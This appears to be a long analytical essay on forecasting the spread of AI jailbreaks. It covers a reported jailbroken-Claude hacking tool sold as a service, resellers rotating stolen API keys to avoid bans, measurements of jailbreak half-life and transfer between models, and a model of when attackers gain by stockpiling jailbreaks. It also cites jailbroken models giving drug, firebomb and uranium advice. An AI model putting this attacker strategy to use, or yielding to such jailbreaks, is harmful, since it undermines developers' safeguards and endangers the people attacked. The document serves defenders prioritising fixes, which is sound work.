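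Trim also claimed to have adapted the tool's instructions to Opus from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Maor considers this a significant escalation, but the evidence for that is thin. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the leaked text as genuine. Fable 5 was offline on 21 June, and much of its protection comes from separate classifiers rather than its system prompt.

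We also don't know how much of the tool's work required a jailbreak, since Opus might have agreed to many of the requests without one. Scanning a website for known flaws is ordinary security work, and the 14 conventional programs do it without AI. A researcher quoted in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) points out that AI models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

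Neither Maor nor Mascellino quotes a response from Anthropic. The company's account covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its section on cyberattacks mentions neither Trim nor the tool. Anthropic published only the cases it found most notable, so it may have detected Trim and the tool without including them.

The public record therefore indicates that Trim had a working product and tried to sell it. Exploitation in the wild is plausible given Trim's statement about income, but there is no evidence of mass use.

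### How a service changes the spread

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum still has to turn the model's answers into an attack. According to Axios, a Cisco study of hackers' conversations with AI found that experienced hackers benefited a great deal, while novices struggled to get past making the tools they needed. A service can do more of this work for them. The buyer of a tool like Trim's supplies a web address and doesn't need to know anything about jailbreaks. But the tool returns a report on flaws, and a novice may not know how to exploit them.

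A service also recovers more easily when the developer blocks its jailbreak. Suppose the developer blocks a copied prompt that 1,000 people are using, and only 50 of them know how to repair it. The other 950 have to wait until somebody posts a new version and they find it. If the same 1,000 people are customers of a service, the seller can restore access for all of them with one repair. The repair may be quick, because a small change in wording can be enough, as it often was after OpenAI's update of November 2023.

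This arrangement is vulnerable because all the customers depend on one supplier. A developer that finds and bans the seller's accounts cuts off every customer at once, which wouldn't be possible if 1,000 people had each copied a prompt. Sellers can protect themselves by using other people's accounts. Anthropic describes resellers that rotate through stolen keys, replacing each one when its allowance runs out. In a separate case, an attacker ran operations on a single stolen key for about three weeks.

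Customers don't need to see the jailbreak, so its use can grow while the prompt stays secret. Unlike the Discord users who kept their prompts off public sites in 2023, a seller can accept every paying customer without sharing the prompt. A forecaster who counted public copies of a typical service's prompt would therefore find none. Trim's case is unusual because the guide came first.

The forecaster could look for advertisements instead, since sellers have to reach customers. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for criminals that resold jailbroken access to Grok. In August 2026 it appeared in Google's search results and had a public page with five price tiers. An advertisement shows that the seller expects demand, but not how many people have paid.

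Services also make it harder for the developer to count how many people use a jailbreak. Suppose the developer is checking the earlier forecast that 1,000 unconnected accounts would use a jailbreak by a certain date. If 1,000 customers reach the model through ten of the seller's accounts, the developer sees ten users and concludes that the forecast was wrong. If a seller instead spreads five customers' traffic over 1,000 stolen keys, the developer could wrongly conclude that the forecast was right. In both cases, grouping requests by shared text would help identify the service, because it is likely to attach much the same instructions to every customer's request. The developer would still have to guess how many customers the service has.

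Price and mistrust limit how many people use these services. Even a modest price apparently put off many of Grok's users, although the seller was a well-known company. Customers of a criminal service also have to trust its operator. The operator of the service described in The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) can read every prompt customers send, including any that name their targets. The resellers who passed off another model as Claude also stole their customers' login details.

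### Earlier services

Criminals were selling jailbroken models long before Trim. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) examined 212 underground services and projects built on language models. Some used open models without safeguards, while others sent jailbreak prompts to commercial models. The researchers recovered 182 such prompts, so outsiders can sometimes obtain the prompts that sellers hide.

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 involved the same division of labour. In February 2025, the company named four people it accused of developing the network's tools. By Microsoft's account, the network collected customers' login details that had been exposed online, used them to enter AI services and altered what the services would produce. Providers then sold this access to users, who made prohibited images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had obtained a court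 order that let it seize a website central to the operation. Such legal action is possible because a service has an operator and infrastructure, which a prompt copied across dozens of forums lacks.

Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that Cato had previously found sellers on BreachForums, another criminal forum, offering jailbroken versions of both companies' models as "uncensored." As with Trim, it is easier to document that these were offered for sale than that anyone bought them.

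### When an open model replaces a jailbreak

An attacker has little reason to jailbreak a model if one without safeguards offers the same help. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Luciferus, a subscription service that can generate malware, was advertised as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has evidence that attackers make this choice. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that run freely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, told a conference that older open models worked well enough for many of them. In one attack on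 a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

These attacks didn't need the best model available. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as finding that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The activity was also easy to detect, so the attackers evidently didn't need much finesse.

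An attacker will prefer the jailbroken model if

*V*ⱼ − *C*ⱼ > *V*ₛ − *C*ₛ

where *V* is what the output is worth to the attacker and *C* is the cost of getting it, with *j* for the jailbroken model and *s* for the substitute. The cost includes money, effort and the risk of losing the account or being identified. The table uses invented values for two tasks.

| Task | Jailbroken model | Open model | Better choice |
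|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Open model |
| Exploit for a well-defended program | 100 − 20 = 80 | 30 − 5 = 25 | Jailbroken model |

The better model is worth a great deal of trouble for the exploit, but for the email the difference in quality is too small to justify the extra trouble. A jailbreak can therefore lose most of its ordinary users to open models while the most ambitious attackers still want it.

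The number of tasks that belong in the second row depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that they have caught up. Flare's *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* maintains that the most advanced autonomous attacks still need models such as Mythos, which run on their developers' servers, where misuse can be monitored and blocked. Both can be right, since an open model may be good enough for most attacks and still fail at the hardest. Even a fairly recent model can be a poor substitute when writing exploits, as Opus 4.8 was for Mythos Preview in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test.

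Attackers' behaviour also suggests that they still want the strongest models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get it, without success. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the period it reported on. Strong safeguards could explain this, but attackers may also have been content with weaker models or gone undetected.

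Resold access, the other resource the NCSC mentions, differs from an open model because the safeguards stay in place. Someone who buys a stolen Claude key still needs a jailbreak for anything Claude refuses. Cheap keys can therefore increase demand for jailbreaks, because they lower the cost of using the guarded model and put the risk on the key's owner. The NCSC's finding would suggest less demand for jailbreaks if most attackers used open models, and possibly more if most used resold access, but neither Johnson nor Martin reports the split.

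An open model can also cost more than a stolen key. In the March guide, Trim suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run GLM-5 without restrictions, which comes to about $2,200 a month if it runs all the time. The stolen Claude key cost $4, although Maor doesn't report how long such a key lasts. An attacker who needs a model only occasionally could pay less by renting the server for an hour, but a service that has to be available all day could not.

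People can also choose a chatbot for misuse because it is more convenient than existing substitutes. X users turned to Grok even though undressing websites and apps already existed, probably because Grok took less effort. A forecaster should compare a jailbreak of a popular chatbot with alternatives that ordinary users would bother to set up.

Trim's design fits this pattern of partial substitution. Trim recommended open models as a fallback when Claude refused, and had GLM-5 write reports, but used Opus 4.8 for the most serious flaws. Trim presumably thought Claude was enough better at this work to justify the trouble of jailbreaking it, although a famous model's name may also have helped attract customers.

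## How long jailbreaks keep working and when attackers use them

Trim announced the hacking tool about 100 days after posting the guide, so the jailbreaks behind it, or replacements for them, had to keep working for months. The jailbreak half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of jailbreaks to stop working. If 100 jailbreaks work on 1 January and 50 of them still work on 1 April, the half-life is three months. If they keep failing at the same rate, 25 will still work on 1 July.

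A jailbreak that stops working within days has little time to spread, but one that will last a year may also go unseen for a while, because its finder can save it for a more capable model.

### 0DIN's counts on three Claude models

The bug bounty programme 0DIN runs its entire catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model as soon as the model comes out. In June 2026, it reported that 130 of them had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

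A half-life calculated from these counts would be meaningless unless 0DIN tested the same jailbreaks each time, and it probably didn't. 0DIN doesn't say how large its catalogue is, but it is likely to grow as researchers submit new jailbreaks. Suppose 60 of the 130 jailbreaks from the first test still worked on Opus 4.8, and 0DIN had since added 31 new ones that also worked. The second count would be 91, which looks like a 30% loss even though 54% of the original jailbreaks had stopped working.

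0DIN calls its count of 11 for Fable 5 a minimum because it had to stop testing when Anthropic took the model offline. Fable 5 also had much stronger safeguards than the Opus models, and a jailbreak that fails on a new model may still work on an older one. Trim's tool reportedly used Opus 4.8, and an attacker who is content with an older model is unaffected by the release of a better-protected one. A half-life therefore has to refer to a particular model, and a jailbreak may remain useful to an attacker until the developer withdraws that model.

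0DIN buys jailbreaks, and the same post advertises its scanning product, so it benefits if customers believe that old jailbreaks keep working. But its counts fall with each model, and it credits Anthropic with the improvement. The decline is therefore probably real, though its rate is unknown.

To measure a half-life, a tester would have to fix a list of jailbreaks, define success in advance and repeat the test on a schedule. Some tests would still end early, as 0DIN's did. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients leave a trial, and they handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating how long something lasts when some cases end before the outcome. The standard estimate multiplies together the shares that survive each failure date:

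S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

*d* is the number of jailbreaks that stop working on a date, and *n* is the number still under test just before it. Suppose a tester follows ten jailbreaks on several models. Two stop working after a month. A developer then takes one model offline, which ends the test for three more. After four months, one of the remaining five stops working. The estimated share still working is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5), or 64%. Dropping the three interrupted cases would give 57%, and assuming they still worked would give 70%.

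### Which jailbreaks carry over to other models

A jailbreak that works on several models has more potential users, and it can keep working on the others after one developer blocks it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called Inception that worked with almost identical wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

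Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They used 20 models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another AI model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

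The study defines a prompt's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest of them. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and zero nine times has a success of 0.9 but a strength of only 0.09. A prompt that scores 0.8 every time has a slightly lower success but is far more useful to someone who wants to paste it once and get an answer.

The researchers then measured how similarly the models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts their lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. For example, if every pair of lists shared 50 prompts, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

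Finally, they tested whether a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They compared randomly chosen prompts that succeeded on the second model with randomly chosen prompts that failed, and measured how often the successful prompt had been stronger on the first model. Guessing would give 0.5. Prediction was better for more similar models, and no highly similar pair had poor transfer. But some dissimilar pairs had good transfer, so a developer can't assume that an unusual model is safe. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

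Similarity between models also seems to be a cause of jailbreak transfer. Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After the training, strong jailbreaks transferred better for all three models.

A jailbreak's strength is convenient for forecasting because a developer can measure it on the day of discovery. If a jailbreak works nearly every time on a competitor's model, the developer has good reason to test it on its own models at once. Before releasing a new model, the developer can also compare it with its previous one and, if the two are very similar, expect old jailbreaks to work again. Outsiders can't make this comparison for models such as Claude or GPT because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

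The study may overstate how well strength predicts transfer, because each of the 10,329 prompts combines a jailbreak with a request. Some requests are so mild that most models will answer them, such as the political lobbying questions that GPT-3.5 answered without any jailbreak. Prompts containing these requests would appear strong on one model and succeed on the next, regardless of the jailbreak used. Averaging each strategy's results over all 313 requests would remove much of this effect.

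The measure also ranks prompts without estimating how many will work, so it could be 0.9 for a model on which only 1% of jailbreaks succeed. The tests covered models without separate safeguard classifiers, which Angell and colleagues recommend because they don't share the model's weaknesses. A jailbreak could transfer to a competitor's model and still be blocked by the competitor's classifier.

### Counting attempts until success

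Language models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applies survival analysis to these repeated attempts, counting attempts instead of time. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, to three small models, repeating each prompt unchanged until the model complied or ten attempts had failed.

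| Model | Prompts that succeeded within ten attempts | Share still resisted after five | Share still resisted after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 of 60 | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 of 60 | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest. The difference between the other two could easily be chance.

Most of Phi-3 Mini's failures came early. About 26 prompts succeeded within five attempts and only five more in the next five, so the chance of success per attempt was roughly 11% at first and 3% later. Topol interprets the early attempts as a period when the guardrails weaken, and suggests extra monitoring or resetting the conversation during that period.

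A simpler explanation is that some prompts were easier than others. Suppose half of the prompts have a 30% chance of success on every attempt and the other half have no chance. On the first attempt, 15% of all prompts succeed. By the sixth, most of the easy prompts have already succeeded and left the test, so only about 4% of the remaining prompts succeed, although no prompt's chances have changed. If every attempt began in a fresh conversation, as the protocol suggests, the model had no memory of earlier attempts, so they could not have worn it down.

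Repeated attempts also multiply scoring errors. In a separate check, the study's AI judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of cases. If it wrongly counted 1% of refusals as successes, ten attempts would produce at least one false success for almost 10% of prompts, which is about Llama's total.

The method is still useful because the number of attempts measures effort. A jailbreak that works half the time gives the user an even chance on the first attempt. One that works 5% of the time takes 14 attempts to reach an even chance, and many people who copied the prompt from a forum would give up before then. If a test reports only how often a prompt succeeds within ten attempts, one that usually works at once could score the same as one that usually works on the ninth try. Anthropic's severity scale makes a similar distinction when it scores ease of weaponization.

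A developer learns less about skilled attackers from the number of attempts, because these attackers can use a program to resend the prompt for hours. They may try to avoid sending so many, however, because a developer can easily spot hundreds of identical requests in its records.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable AI system, but a saved jailbreak may stop working before then. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, describes this choice with a simple model. In the essay, "jailbreak" covers elaborate systems of AI agents as well as single prompts.

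If the jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months and the attacker waits *d* months, the chance that it still works is 2^(−d/h). Let *t* be the time models' capabilities take to double. The essay sets this at 4.3 months, based on figures from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can earn. If a jailbroken model helps an attacker steal $100 today, it will help steal $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The value of a working jailbreak therefore grows as 1 + d/t, and the expected value of waiting is

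U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

To find the best delay, we differentiate with respect to *d*:

U′(d) = 2^(−d/h) × [1/t − (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t)]

The first term in the brackets is what another month of waiting adds, and the second is the expected loss from the chance that the jailbreak fails during that month. The attacker should wait until they are equal, which happens when 1 + d/t = h/(t ln 2). Solving for *d* gives

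d* = h/ln 2 − t

or zero if the result is negative. If jailbreaks fail at a constant rate, h/ln 2 is their average life. The rule is therefore to wait for the average life of a jailbreak minus one doubling time.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
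| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

Waiting raises the attacker's expected value once the half-life exceeds about three months. With a half-life of six months (last column), the gain is only about a fifth, and the attacker has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A cautious attacker, or one who needs money this month, would use the jailbreak immediately.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

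The exact delays depend heavily on how the value grows, and the essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than its straight line. If the value doubled every time capability doubled, the expected value would be 2^(d/t − d/h). With a half-life of six months, this rises forever, so the attacker should never use the jailbreak. If today's model is already good enough for the attacker's purpose, the value stops growing and there is no reason to wait. Many of the attackers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in late 2026 seem to have been in this position, since cheap open models were enough for them.

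The formula also leaves out impatience. Suppose an attacker values money received a year from now half as much as the same sum today. With a half-life of six months, this has the same effect as shortening the half-life to four months, and the best delay falls from 4.4 months to 1.5.

A more basic problem with the model is that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. Let *b* be the chance that using it now leads the developer to find and block it. An attacker who uses it now, and again at the best later date if it survives, can expect 1 + (1 − b)U, compared with U from waiting alone. Using it now is therefore better whenever *b* is less than 1/U, which is 53% for a half-life of 12 months and 82% for six months. Holding a jailbreak back completely makes sense mainly for an attacker whose plans are so conspicuous that the developer would probably notice, since someone with a small, quiet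 task can do it now and keep the jailbreak.

Jailbreaks are also unlikely to fail at a steady rate. Many probably stop working at the same time, when a developer releases a new model or classifier, and the attacker is waiting for a new model. If using the jailbreak on the next model is worth twice as much to the attacker as using it now, waiting is better only if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of working on that model. If the chance is one in eight, using it on the next model has to be worth more than eight times as much. Measurements of how often jailbreaks transfer between successive models would therefore be more useful than an average half-life for predicting whether attackers will wait.

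Attackers have little reason to stockpile jailbreaks if they can easily find new ones. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. An equally skilled team of attackers could use a jailbreak immediately and find another once it was blocked, at least on that model.

Jailbreaks may be getting scarcer on the best-protected models. The CNAS briefing reports that, by January 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defensive method in more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. They still found narrower ones, and in February the AI Security Institute developed a more powerful method of attack. Better safeguards give an attacker who already has a jailbreak a reason to save it, because it is harder to replace, but they also make it more likely to stop working before it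 is used.

The essay concedes that some developers don't strengthen their safeguards in response to new attacks, and that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. A jailbreak may keep working on those models for years, but so many others would also work that attackers would gain little by saving one for later.

### How long secret software flaws survive

The essay compares jailbreaks with zero-days, which governments and companies are known to collect and save. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), provides the best-known measurements of how long zero-days last. They obtained data on more than 200 flaws from a private group that finds and exploits them, and checked when each became public.

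SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that zero-day software flaws went an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter took more than 9.5 years. Building an exploit took about 22 days, and its owner could then expect to use it for years.

These figures roughly fit the constant rate of failure that the timing model assumes. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies a half-life of 4.8 years, with a quarter of the flaws public after 2.0 years and a quarter still secret after 9.6 years. The actual flaws became public a little faster at the start. RAND's other main result fits less well. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year,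 while a half-life of 4.8 years would imply about 13%. Which of RAND's measures to use therefore depends on the question.

Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. The timing formula gives a delay of 7.7 months for an average life of one year. For RAND's longer average, it gives about six and a half years, during which capabilities would have to double 18 times, so the formula is not a useful guide to delays that long.

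RAND's sample is also narrow. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls it small and potentially idiosyncratic, and Ablon (2017), in a talk with the same title as the report, warned that the results apply only to similar collections. Ablon would have preferred to compare several private collections but had only one to compare with public records. The study could therefore measure how often a flaw became public, but not how often a rival found it and kept it secret.

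Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last nearly as long as these software flaws. Software can stay in use for years, but AI developers replace leading models every few months. A developer can also block a jailbreak for all its users at once, without telling anyone.

Checking whether a stockpiled jailbreak still works is also riskier than checking a software exploit. The owner of an exploit can run it on a private copy of the program as often as they like without the program's maker finding out. But a jailbreak has to be sent to the developer's servers, and every check leaves a record that the developer might examine. Testing on an open model instead would avoid this, but Angell and colleagues' results suggest that it would be informative only if the two models were alike, and it would reveal nothing about the developer's classifiers.

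### What public spread leaves out

According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. It gives no examples, and stockpiling would leave little evidence. The claim in its title is therefore a prediction from the model rather than an observation.

The essay also describes a second group of attackers, who have the skills to build strong jailbreaks but haven't built any because current models are too weak to be useful to them. Nobody could detect these attackers by looking for hidden jailbreaks, since they have none yet. They would start only when a model became useful enough to them, and their attacks might then be much stronger than the public ones.

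If either group is large, the public spread of jailbreaks is weak evidence about the most capable attackers. Forum posts, votes and reposts come from people who are willing to share, and sharing a jailbreak reduces its value to its owner. A forecast of mass use can still be accurate, because a technique that only one group holds can't reach mass use until somebody sells, leaks or independently discovers it. But a low forecast of mass use doesn't mean that serious attacks are unlikely. When a developer sees no public sign of a dangerous jailbreak, it may be that nobody can break the model, or that skilled attackers don't yet think it's worth breaking.

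If attackers are saving their best techniques for a model capable enough to justify using them, past launches would also be a poor guide to the days after a major release. For example, serious misuse might have taken months to appear after each of a developer's first five launches, but attackers could use several saved techniques on the first day of the sixth, with no public discussion beforehand.

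Developers could check their own records for signs that attackers save jailbreaks until a new model launches. They could take the successful jailbreaks that first appeared in the week after a launch, exclude any that were already public, since some users would have learned those from someone else, and try the rest on the previous model. If most work there too, and the accounts involved have no history of trial and error, the attackers may have been saving them. If most fail on the previous model, people probably developed them for the new one.

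### Finders who go public, and reports that go nowhere

People who find jailbreaks but don't want to misuse them also choose when to reveal them, which affects how long the jailbreaks keep working. In June 2026, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. Publication gives everyone the technique, including the developer, which can start on a fix immediately.

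A finder can instead announce that a jailbreak exists and keep the prompt private. Nobody can copy the prompt, but other people learn from the announcement that a search is worthwhile. The developer has to get the details from the finder or look for the finder's conversations in its own records. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for at most 30 days, so it would have about a month to find those conversations.

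The record of the Inception jailbreak casts doubt on the expectation that, if developers act on private reports, jailbreaks will stop working sooner, before many people learn of them. The CERT Coordination Center notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, and Meta and X later. It published its note on the jailbreak on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices.

The CERT Coordination Center wrote that various affected companies had responded and changed their services. Yet of the seven companies listed in its note, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement. DeepSeek called the reported problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists Anthropic's status as "Unknown", so it doesn't show whether Anthropic had changed its services.

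The note credits David Kuszmar with discovering Inception. In July 2026, his article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), described several weaknesses that affected nearly all the major language models and called for slower deployment and more transparency. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, puts the number of jailbreaks at seven, two of which worked on Claude. The jailbroken models gave out recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium.

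Kuszmar says Anthropic had marked both Claude jailbreaks as "resolved". A few days before the company went public, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. Kuszmar also complains that Anthropic did not answer the reports about it. If this is right, the jailbreak still worked more than a year and a half after the first notice, and attackers did not need to reword the prompts.

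Anthropic may never have fixed the problem, may have fixed it in one model and lost the fix when it trained the next, or may have decided that the answers were too harmless to block. The CERT note rates both of its jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, and a petrol bomb recipe is easy to find elsewhere, but harmlessness would be a weaker defence for advice on uranium enrichment. The evidence that the jailbreak kept working comes from the person who made the complaint, and nobody can calculate a half-life from a single jailbreak, especially one that became news because it had survived.

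Inception's long life also doesn't mean that many people used it. Persistence gives a jailbreak more time to spread without making anyone want it.

Developers may have a legal reason not to answer jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help people suing it for negligence. They don't show that this is why any particular report went unanswered, and overworked staff could also be the cause. Finders who report a jailbreak privately to keep it secret sometimes publish it if they get no answer, to force a fix.

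Secrecy agreements can also keep a jailbreak working longer when it affects several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic don't clearly allow a finder to warn the other companies affected. One developer could block the jailbreak while it still worked on the other companies' models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks avoids this. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a secrecy agreement, report the same jailbreak to other developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

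In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix the jailbreaks reported to it. Such an organisation would have to retest each jailbreak on every new model. Otherwise, it would have recorded Inception as fixed on the day Anthropic marked it "resolved".

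## Which signals predict mass use, and how to order fixes

Nobody appears to have published a study that records the early signs of a jailbreak's spread and then counts how many people used it, so a developer deciding now what to fix can only compare the cases on record. Those cases suggest eight signals of mass use, some of which are available on the day someone finds the jailbreak.

### Eight signals compared

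| Signal | Case behind it | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posting | The prompt families of 2023 | At disclosure | About 91% of the posted families stayed small |
| Several platforms | The same families | About three weeks after the first post | A family with more posts will reach more platforms by chance |
| Rising votes | JailbreakChat | Days or weeks after posting | Votes show approval, and nobody has compared them with use |
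| Ease of use | One-click image editing with Grok | At discovery or launch | Most of the 2023 prompts were easy to paste, and few spread |
| Demand | Sexualized images on X | Before anyone finds the jailbreak | It gives no date: Grok's surge came nearly eight months after the first report |
| Transfer to other models | Inception, which worked on eight services | At discovery, by testing other models | A jailbreak can work everywhere and still attract few users |
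| Packaging for sale | Trim's hacking tool | 82 or 100 days after the guide | An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone paid |
| Lack of substitutes | The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5, whose results weaker models could match | At discovery, by giving other models the same tasks | People ignore substitutes that take more effort, as Grok's users did |

A jailbreak that appears on several platforms, gains votes or goes on sale has already begun to spread, so these signals are probably more reliable. But a developer that waits to act until a jailbreak moves from a forum to a prompt website loses about three weeks, roughly as long as Anthropic needed to build and release its Fable 5 classifier.

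A developer can check ease of use, transfer and substitutes on the first day by running tests. It can also estimate demand by counting how often its own records show users asking for what the jailbreak unlocks and being refused. Outsiders can't see those records, so a developer should be able to forecast better than a researcher who watches forums.

Ease of use and demand probably deserve the most weight, because both were present in the Grok case, the only one with millions of recorded outputs. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one case that mostly involved a weak safeguard rather than a jailbreak. The case also suggests that the two signals matter together, because demand alone had not caused a surge before X made editing a photo almost effortless. A reasonable first guess, which a developer would still have to test, is that a jailbreak will spread if it is public, works within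 a try or two, unlocks something many people want and has no equally convenient substitute.

### Which lessons carry over from software

Most of the delay in repairing ordinary software comes after the patch exists. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's KEV list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair was 43 days. The developer of a hosted model avoids this delay because it both makes the fix and installs it, the roles that CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* calls supplier and deployer.

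Open models are harder to fix than vulnerable software. The owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch, but an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version, and the developer can't recall the copies. A forecast of misuse is therefore useful mainly before release.

Attackers can also repair a blocked jailbreak more easily than a patched software exploit. A good software patch removes the flaw, so every exploit that relied on it stops working. Blocking a jailbreak's known wording leaves the model's weakness in place, so forecasts and fixes have to cover a family of prompts, whereas a single CVE number is usually enough for software.

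Jailbreaks have no such number and no common catalogue. If two developers receive the same jailbreak from different finders, they cannot look it up to learn that it is the same one, or that a third company has already seen attackers use it. Bounty programmes such as 0DIN keep their own catalogues, and the severity scales proposed in 2026 would rate jailbreaks but would not create a shared, dated record of them.

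The evidence of use is private too. Anyone can run a decoy server and record attacks on a software flaw, but only the developer can see who is sending a jailbreak to its model. This is partly an advantage for the developer, which has every request to its own service, at least until it deletes them, while EPSS relies on partial records of attacks.

The number of days before software flaws are exploited is therefore a poor guide to jailbreaks, and so are the weights that EPSS gives to its inputs. The methods used to study software flaws are more useful. A forecaster should follow every jailbreak from discovery, including those nobody uses, and settle the forecast's inputs before the outcome is known. Evidence of actual use should count for more than a severity score, and developers should expect to leave many findings for later.

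### A rule for ordering fixes

A developer can turn a forecast into an order of work with a simple ratio:

Priority = (H × U × S) / W

H is the harm from one use of the jailbreak. U is the number of uses expected before the fix if it waits for the next regular update, say in 30 days. S is the share of those uses that the fix would stop, allowing for people who reword the prompt. W is the number of days one team would need to make the fix.

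The reason for dividing by the work is easiest to see with two jailbreaks and one team. Let *h* be the harm per day that each fix would prevent. If the team fixes A first, B goes on causing harm during the W(A) days spent on A, which costs h(B) × W(A). If it fixes B first, the delay to A costs h(A) × W(B). Fixing A first is better when

h(B) × W(A) < h(A) × W(B), or h(A)/W(A) > h(B)/W(B)

If use is steady over the same 30 days, ranking by this ratio gives the same order as the formula above. A fix can't prevent uses that occur while the team is building it, but the order of fixes doesn't change those uses.

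The table applies the rule to three invented jailbreaks. One unit of harm is the harm from one use of the mild jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Harm per use | Expected uses | Share stopped | Work | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and mild | 1 | 100,000 | 60% | 5 days | 12,000 |
| Sold as a service | 100 | 2,000 | 40% | 8 days | 10,000 |
| Obscure and dangerous | 10,000 | 10 | 90% | 15 days | 6,000 |

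A fix would stop a small share of the service's use because its seller can repair the jailbreak for every customer at once. The share is high for the dangerous jailbreak because the few people who know it may have no replacement. The mild jailbreak ranks first here because it is so popular and fairly quick to fix, even though a severity scale would put it last.

For an open model that people have already downloaded, S is zero, so the priority is also zero, however great the harm. The team's time is better spent on the next release.

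### When the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten

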